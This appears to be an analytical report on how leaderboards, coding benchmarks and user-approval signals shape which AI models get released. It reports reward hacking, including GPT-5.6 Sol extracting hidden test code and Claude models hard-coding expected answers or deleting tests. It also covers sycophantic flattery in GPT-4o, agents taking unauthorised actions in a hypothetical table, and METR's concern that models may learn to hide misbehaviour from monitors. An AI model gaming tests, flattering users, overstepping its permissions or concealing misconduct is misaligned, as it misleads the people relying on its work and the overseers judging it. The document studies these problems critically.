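The researchers tested the effect by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so luck could easily produce a gap of 17. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Luck alone is less likely to explain a gap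 of 38 points, although the margins of error overlap slightly and this was only one pair.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of testing more variants, but their two reported results are inconsistent. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while another reports about 50 points from 20 variants. Under the best-of-N formula, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second requires about 27.

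LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects, correctly, that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily and that it determines the result. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point gain is close to what luck alone would produce. If each variant received 3,000 votes, its rating would have a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would look about 14 points better than it was.

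LMArena says that any larger gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This assumes that the version voters prefer is the better one. If voters favour confident answers whose errors they cannot spot, choosing among 27 variants will tend to make the released model more confidently wrong, and collecting more votes will not correct this. When LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that the company can choose that model because of its score.

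LMArena also disputed that it had favoured large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. This would remove most of the effect of luck on the score, but companies could still select for whatever voters like.

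Private testing also gives developers training data, because the arena's visitors send prompts to each variant. Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions resembling those on the arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment did not measure a gain in human votes. The result still suggests that a developer can do much better on arena-like questions without making a model more useful elsewhere.

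### The version of Llama 4 that people could not download

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, gave an arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version developers could download was different.

Willison (2025) also quotes the arena's operator as saying that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the ranked model to appeal to human voters. The operator published more than 2,000 of that model's contests. The Decoder (2025) found that the model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the operator added it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark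 rankings*.

Meta had described the ranked version as "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena did not expressly forbid customised versions. But a business that chose Llama 4 for its rank would have received a different version from the one ranked. The downloadable version's drop to 32nd place shows that voters liked its conversation much less, but not that it was worse at programming or mathematics, which a buyer might care about more.

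### Correcting for length and style

An arena can try to remove the advantage of long answers statistically. To do this, its operator adds a term for length to the rating formula:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s_A − s_B + γ · d

Here p is the probability that model A wins, s_A and s_B are the corrected strengths of the two models, d is how much longer A's answer is, and γ measures how much voters favour length. Voters compare the same two models many times, with answers of different lengths, so the operator can estimate γ from how the results change with d.

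If A wins 60 percent of its contests with B, the left side of the equation is 0.41. If A's answers are usually longer and the extra length contributes 0.25 to that figure, the difference in strength is the remaining 0.16. Under the corrected ratings, A would win about 54 percent of votes if the answers were equally long. An operator can add similar terms for headings, lists and bold type.

In August 2024, the arena introduced a correction for length and formatting. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, fell in the corrected ranking, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction gives developers much less reason to select a variant for either trait, but it can also take deserved credit away from answers that are longer because they leave less out. It doesn't adjust for traits missing from its formula, so a developer may still gain from flattering answers.

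### Code that passes the tests

A program can check whether code works, so coding benchmarks don't have to rely on votes, which depend on taste. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code from before a repair, with a description of the fault, and writes a patch. A program then runs hidden tests to check whether the patch fixes the fault without breaking anything else. This closely resembles the verifiable reward that developers use to train coding assistants. A buyer, however, wants a patch that colleagues will accept and can maintain.

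METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared the benchmark's test results with the judgements of four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a project. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by humans that the projects had already accepted, and they did not know who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for their strictness.

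Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' patches that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some patches ignored the project's standards or were needlessly long. Others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the fault. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. When maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems.

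GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar test results, with 61 and 63 passing patches, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality than that of Anthropic's models. A company choosing by the benchmark would have had almost no reason to prefer either model, although its programmers would probably have noticed the difference.

The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so later ones may do better. An earlier METR study compared test results with METR's own code review, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model. Its tasks were also much harder. The original human patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

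### When the model cheats on the test

A model can also pass by exploiting the test itself. METR (2026) found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR counts a result as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy to get it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

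METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. Its estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

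The first treatment, which METR normally uses, puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three figures a reliable measure of the model's ability. It judged from the long-term trend, and from other scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

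A company that selected among candidates by the third figure would favour those that cheat most. The first figure penalises cheating only when METR detects it, so a candidate that hid its cheating better would do better than one that cheated openly. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so two testers who worded them differently could rank the same models differently.

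### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Sometimes the model behaves properly but the benchmark is flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one.

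The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the description did not. One test, for example, tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the whole benchmark was flawed. Even if every problem that OpenAI did not audit was sound, its count means that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 percent, were flawed. A model that failed those and solved all the others would score 83.6 percent, so by early 2026 there was little room left for legitimate improvement.

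OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, and each could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of it, for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, it recalled a setting from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem description did not. A company using this score to choose among the top-ranked models could therefore pick the one that had memorized the most of the benchmark.

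The Decoder points out that OpenAI might have had a strategic reason to discredit the benchmark, because it and its rivals were competing for small leads on it. However, OpenAI published examples that others can check, and the evidence was as damaging to its own model as to the others.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard for tracking AI progress, described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, also switched to it. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated check, followed by deeper review with AI agents and a researcher, identified 200 tasks (27.4 percent) as broken, while human engineers found 249 (34.1 percent). In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation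 and acknowledged that such benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions.

If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 73 percent by the first count and 66 percent by the second. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed some broken tasks. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement correctly. A higher score on these tasks gives a buyer little reason to expect better software.

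### A fault that customers could see

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes made failing tests pass by special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers instead of solving the problem in general. Anthropic traced this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning in the model's system card. It did not detect the behaviour in trials with users before the launch, because it mostly occurred after several failed attempts at a difficult programming task. Anthropic found it by using automated classifiers on training records, and reduced it before release but did not eliminate it.

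Programmers soon complained that the model offered to delete tests, switch off checks on their code and write the expected answers into programs. Anthropic's Alex Albert later told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the model had been a "little bit over-eager". A major aim for the next version, Claude Sonnet 4, was to follow instructions more closely, especially in programming.

Anthropic measured the change with tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. One task was to write a function that calculates integrals, but one of its four tests expected 0.152621 when the right answer was about 0.8427. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the wrong number into its program, even when the instructions told it to report incorrect tests instead. Claude Opus 4 did the same without those instructions, but with them it kept its correct program and told the user about the mistake.

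Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated 78 percent of the time on these impossible tasks, while Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each cheated 51 percent of the time. With the added instructions, the rates were 80 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 19 percent for Opus 4 and 7 percent for Sonnet 4. Customers could therefore largely stop the new models from cheating by asking them not to. Anthropic first published a rate of 5 percent for Opus 4 with the instructions, and later corrected it to 19 percent.

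The improvement looks larger in the company's publicity. Its launch announcement said both new models were 65 percent less likely to use shortcuts on tasks that invited them, and Albert put the cut at about 80 percent. On the impossible tasks without added instructions, the rate fell from 78 to 51 percent, a cut of about a third. Later models still had the fault. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's later system cards, gives rates of cheating on impossible coding problems of 45 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. With instructions not to cheat, these fell to 37.5 and 20 percent. The tasks may have changed between these tests, so the rates do not show whether the problem grew or shrank after 2025.

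It is hard to say how much of the improvement the complaints caused. Anthropic knew about the fault before its customers did and already had reasons to fix it. But the complaints made the fault risky to leave alone, because customers were judging the next model partly by whether it still had the fault.

Customers could notice special-casing unusually easily, for several reasons. The code they received contained the evidence, often with a comment in which the model described the special case it had added for a test. A program that only returns prepared answers also fails as soon as it gets a new input, usually while the person who requested it still remembers which assistant wrote it. And customers ran the model far more often than testers had. If a fault appears in one session in 1,000, a trial of 200 sessions has an 82 percent chance of missing it, but a million sessions will produce about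 1,000 cases.

Other faults are harder to notice or to trace to the assistant. A security hole may do no harm until an attacker finds it a year later, when nobody connects it with the choice of assistant. Untidy code costs a company money gradually, and a customer without programmers may never read it. If a benchmark score depends on remembered answers, customers can't tell from their own work, which may only be a little worse than expected.

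Customers who reject obvious special-casing may also end up favouring models that do it less obviously, for example by leaving out the comment that discloses it. METR had a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

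## User approval, continued use and user welfare

A programmer who is given a program that only appears to work finds out when it fails on a new input, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or forgive a brother may never find out whether the advice was good. Companies still want to know whether people who ask for such advice are satisfied, but "satisfied" can mean at least four different things.

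### Four meanings of satisfaction

Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister about money and asks a chatbot who is right. The chatbot says she is and drafts a sharp message, which she sends. The company can easily measure her approval of that answer by whether she clicks thumbs-up or picks it over another answer shown beside it. It can also see whether she returns. Companies track this as retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, or as daily active users, the number who use the product on a given day.

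It is harder to measure her endorsement on reflection, meaning whether she is still glad of the advice a month later, once she has thought it over. Actual benefit is harder still, because it is the difference between how her life went and how it would have gone without the chatbot. If the sisters would otherwise have made up within a week and now don't speak, the advice did harm, even if she still believes it was right.

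User approval, continued use and user welfare can each differ from the others. A user may dislike an answer that saves them from a bad investment. Someone who gets half an answer to a tax question comes back the same evening, when a complete answer may have met their needs until the next year.

A company records clicks and visits automatically, but it has to ask people again weeks later to learn about endorsement. To learn about benefit, it also has to compare them with similar people who used a different version or none. A short A/B test therefore mostly measures approval and return. Both are worth watching, since OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and people often return to a product because it helps them. But a company that selects the version with the highest approval and return may not be selecting the one that helps people most.

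### How use can rise while benefit falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of people who use a product more than they would like. They designed it for feeds of posts and videos, but it can also describe a chatbot's replies. The user sometimes considers whether another reply is worth her time, and sometimes keeps reading on impulse, as people keep eating potato chips.

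After each reply, the user still has a good reason to continue with probability q. While she does, a reply is worth v̄ to her on average, and to read it she gives up W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. Once she has no good reason to continue, further replies are worth nothing to her, and she still gives up W for each one. She would then like to leave, but each reply tempts her to read another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". A chatbot might raise p by ending every answer with an intriguing offer to say more.

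The worthwhile part of a conversation lasts 1/(1 − q) replies on average, and the impulsive part adds p/(1 − p). This gives

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

A user who expects the benefit to be negative stays away, so both quantities are zero. The results below use W = 1 and v̄ = 2.

| Version of the chatbot | q | p | Average length | Average benefit |
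|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 replies | 2 |
| More tempting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 replies | 1 |
| More tempting still | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 replies | 0 |
| Too tempting | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| Useful for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 replies | 3 |
| Useful for longer still | 3/4 | 0 | 4 replies | 4 |

A company that sees only the length of conversations cannot distinguish between two versions that both have four replies, one with no benefit to users and one with a benefit of 4. If it keeps making the chatbot more tempting, each test looks like a success until users abruptly quit. The company in this model wants to benefit its users and goes wrong only because it treats their behaviour as a record of what they want.

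Tempting replies can also be better replies. Suppose their value rises with temptation, so that v̄ = 2 + 2p. The benefit then rises to a peak of 3 when p is 1/2 and conversations last three replies. Conversations keep getting longer as p increases further, but the benefit falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.84 and conversations last 7.4 replies. Pursuing longer use would help these users for a while and then harm them, so early evidence that use and benefit rise together does not show that they will keep doing so.

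In this model, whether users return is better evidence of benefit than how long they stay, because they come back only if they expect to gain. But it doesn't show how much they gain. The model also assumes that users can estimate their own benefit accurately. Flattery could undermine this assumption. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user she was right, she has less reason to suspect that the conversation hurt her, and she might keep returning even though the chatbot is harming her. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a user's reflective judgement as her real interest, so their model allows for people who use a system without endorsing it, but not for people who endorse a system that doesn't benefit them.

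### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update of GPT-4o shows what can happen when a company chooses a model by whether users approve of it and come back. OpenAI has described the episode, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported on it for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

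OpenAI made several changes to training, including adding users' clicks to the reward and introducing new ways to use fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes, picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those with some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, how often users returned had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, although some researchers had objected in 2023 when the company started tracking how often people used the product.

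HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone. A member of the team told the Times that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in extravagant language. OpenAI says that some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off", and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. However, three employees told the Times that the team had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI released the model despite its testers' doubts because the fixed test sets looked good and trial users liked it.

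The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

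The training fault was the balance of rewards, which would have made the model more flattering even if OpenAI had trained only one version. OpenAI then made a selection error by releasing HH, which a test for sycophancy or a rule letting the tone team stop a launch could have prevented. The small number of finalists also suggests that the flattery came mostly from training. Choosing one of five versions, for example, carries at most 2.3 bits of information, far too little to create a new manner of speaking.

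The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because both relied on users' clicks. If people click thumbs-up for undeserved praise, running the test on more users only makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI also made a selection decision when it went back to an older version, called GG, from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose GG anyway to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A milder form of the flattery therefore stayed in use because it came in the same model as abilities that OpenAI could measure.

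### User signals after the withdrawal

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could mean asking users later what they thought of the advice, or counting how many were still using ChatGPT after a month. The statement does not specify which, and the two measures could favour different models.

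OpenAI had trained models on users' preferences well before April 2025. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how the company trained the original GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on these preferences improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on the public leaderboard LMArena. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily use as "a 'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

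If the Journal's sources are right, the thumbs-up reward involved in the April failure was added to a method that had already worked commercially for a year. A company has more reason to repair such a method than to abandon it, and OpenAI says it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Many users disliked its colder tone, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

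The conflict between safety and growth became explicit in October, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year. Google's Gemini app had just become popular for its image generator, so competition, as well as GPT-5's tone, could have caused the pressure.

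OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong said that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. A company can set a target for daily users without trying to maximise the time each person spends, so it could truthfully deny maximising time while choosing models by whether users return. OpenAI has even added a message that encourages people to take a break in long sessions, which probably reduces time spent. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a pause for reflection shortens conversations and makes them more beneficial. If OpenAI judged the break message only by its effect on use, the message would look like a failure.

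In December 2025 Altman sent staff a "code red" memo that put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms the memo through its own source, and Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, discussing on stage a push to improve the models faster.

The evidence on user signals is thinner. The Journal quotes the memo as calling for "better use of user signals" and adding that OpenAI should be at the top of leaderboards like LMArena. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* repeats these words from the Journal, so it is not separate confirmation. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI was returning to the kind of signal behind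 the April failure, with more checks. The quotation does not establish that the models released afterwards were more sycophantic.

### Experiments on flattering advice

The April episode cannot show how flattery affects people, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no outcomes for users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), at Stanford University and Carnegie Mellon University, ran controlled experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed a user's past or planned actions 49 percent more often.

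Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers used 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

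These rates need careful interpretation. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers made each model give a one-word verdict on the Reddit disputes, which is not how people usually get advice. For the other questions, they counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For a typical model, this left 885 of 3,027 replies to general requests for advice. The researchers report that other ways of counting also show models endorsing actions much more often than people do.

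They then tested the effects of such replies on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit's readers had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

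In the last experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot, GPT-4o, to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified in one randomly assigned group and as unreasonable and unjustified in the other. The table gives the estimated effects of the affirming replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

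| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

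People gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more. The experiment that varied whether replies were attributed to an AI or a human was not in the 2025 preprint, so it is a replication by the same team, with results that follow the same pattern. People trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed human, but its replies influenced them just as much. A warm tone made no significant difference to their judgement of the conflict, which suggests that making a chatbot sound less friendly would not remove the effect.

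Participants in the experiments also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, as a small measure of behaviour. Seventy-five percent of those who had received the critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received the affirming replies.

No group in the comparison received balanced advice, so the results show only that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that condemns them. They may like a chatbot that considers both sides just as much as one that flatters them, in which case a company could reduce flattery without losing users. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing group and explain that participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

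Another limitation of the live chat is that nobody had independently judged the conflicts discussed in it, so some participants may have been in the right. Being more willing to apologise does not benefit someone who did nothing wrong. The disputes taken from Reddit avoid this problem, but participants only imagined being involved in them.

The researchers measured approval directly, but they measured continued use only by people's stated intention to return, right after one session, and benefit only by their willingness to repair a relationship. They did not ask participants weeks later whether they were glad of the advice. The finding that approval and one plausible part of benefit moved in opposite directions is strong, because participants were randomly assigned and the result held in all three experiments. The paper's claim that sycophancy "drives engagement" goes further than the evidence,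 which is about what people expected to do.

### Conversations that people may come to regret

Records of real conversations can show how common harmful advice is in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using software that kept users' messages private. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

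The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, Claude agreed with users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. In others, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied complete messages, including emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before sending.

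Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the user did next. In a few cases, users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and expressed regret, writing things like "it wasn't me". Their comments are direct evidence of whether users still approved of Claude's help after reflection, but they come only from people who returned to complain, so they can't be used to estimate how many others were content.

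The researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This agrees with the experiments on flattery, and these ratings came from people using a product in their own time for real problems. But users chose which conversations to rate, and the subject might explain part of the difference. If people are more grateful for help with a relationship than with a spreadsheet, conversations about relationships would get better ratings even if the risky replies had no effect.

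Sharma and colleagues found a related weakness in a reward model whose Anthropic-style training had rewarded helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for harm. They offer two explanations for users' ratings. Ratings given on the spot may miss what people want in the long run, or people may want to hand over some of their decisions. If people do want this, a company that overrode the preference would be substituting its own values for theirs.

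Severe cases are so rare that approval ratings hardly select for them directly. Suppose one version of a chatbot has them in 1 of 1,000 conversations and another in 2 of 1,000, and users approve of 90 percent of the severe conversations but only 80 percent of the rest. The second version's approval rate would be 0.01 percentage points higher, a difference no ordinary trial would detect. Selection is more likely to increase severe cases indirectly, by favoring mild agreement, which is common enough to change the average approval rate. If the same tendency makes a chatbot agree with a user's view of a colleague and with a user's delusion, selecting for the first kind of agreement will also increase the second.

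Sharma and colleagues also found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They could not tell whether this was caused by changes in the model, in the users or in the kinds of people who give ratings.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a reason not to treat more use as a sign of more benefit, but it does not show that use caused the harm, because people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

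The same uncertainty surrounds the most serious cases. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of these people would have been ill without a chatbot, and neither figure shows how many. A company can choose between versions without knowing that number, but it needs to know whether one version makes such crises more likely than another. Measures of user approval and of how often users return don't show this.

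### Whether users and buyers punish flattery

There is a serious argument that the market corrects this problem by itself. Users forced OpenAI to withdraw HH within days, after the company's own tests had failed to stop its release. Flattery makes a chatbot useless for anyone who wants to know whether a business plan is sound, and users who discover that the praise is automatic have a reason to stop using it.

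The episode supports only part of this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained about the model as OpenAI's "most vocal users", but trial users had preferred it. Most people may have enjoyed the praise a little while a minority hated it. If so, the minority decided the outcome by embarrassing the company in public, which works only when the fault is obvious enough to mock. GG, which flattered users less conspicuously, remained in use.

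People also have to recognise flattery before they can object to it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and they used such words about as often for the chatbot that criticised them. If this is typical, complaints will remove extravagant praise but leave agreement that sounds like an independent opinion. The researchers suggest that people's preferences might change if they could see that a chatbot was being sycophantic, but they did not test this.

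Some users have knowingly defended the warmer models. One told Altman that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o were "a measure of success". No outsider is better placed to judge whether the companionship was worth having, and a company that dismissed this user's view could remove something valuable. But the user was still attached to the model when they made the comment. The same opinion from people who had stopped using GPT-4o months earlier would be stronger evidence of benefit.

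Business customers have different reasons for choosing a model. An employer gains nothing when a chatbot praises a faulty contract, and a company that buys a coding assistant can check whether the software works. If these buyers supply enough of the revenue, developers will have a reason to select for accuracy. This part of the market appears to matter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses.

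That report does not show that Anthropic won these customers through accuracy, since price, speed or coding ability could also explain it. A strong business market also does not guarantee better personal advice, because a business that tests an assistant on contracts and code learns little about what the same model tells an employee who asks whether to apologise to a friend. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and even the least sycophantic endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

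## Safety checks, regulators and government buyers

A flattering chatbot can keep its users because many of them never learn how its advice harmed them. A developer's safety staff can refuse to release a model, a regulator can order it off the market, and a government department can decline to buy it, and none of them has to rely on users' impressions. They usually apply a threshold that a model either passes or fails, which affects the model's traits differently from a ranking.

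### Passing a test and winning a ranking

Suppose a developer trains eight versions of an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software. The developer measures how many of 100 difficult tasks each version completes and how often it takes actions nobody authorised. More persistent versions tend to complete more tasks and take unauthorised actions more often.

| Version | Oversteps per 1,000 tasks | Difficult tasks completed |
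|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 61 |
| B | 4 | 64 |
| C | 5 | 70 |
| D | 8 | 69 |
| E | 9 | 74 |
| F | 12 | 78 |
| G | 15 | 77 |
| H | 20 | 83 |

A company that ranked the versions by safety would release A, and one that ranked them by completed tasks would release H. Suppose a company instead sets a limit of 10 oversteps per 1,000 tasks. This rules out F, G and H, but it gives the company no reason to prefer A to E among the five that pass. If the company then chooses the passing version that completes the most tasks, it will release E, which oversteps more than the other four.

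The limit also affects what engineers work on. Reducing A's oversteps from 2 to 1 gains the company nothing, but reducing F's from 12 to 10 would let the company release a version that completes 78 tasks instead of 74. Engineers will tend to work on versions just outside the limit and stop once they pass. If the company lowered the limit to 5, it would release C instead of E, so where the limit is set matters more than any safety differences among the versions that pass.

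Chance affects the result most when a model is close to the threshold. If the company tests each version on 1,000 tasks, H has only about a 1 percent chance of passing by luck, but F has about a 35 percent chance of passing and E has about a 29 percent chance of failing. If the company tests F three times, unchanged and on new tasks each time, F has a 72 percent chance of passing at least once. A threshold is therefore good at stopping very bad models but doesn't reliably separate the borderline ones that it encourages developers to make.

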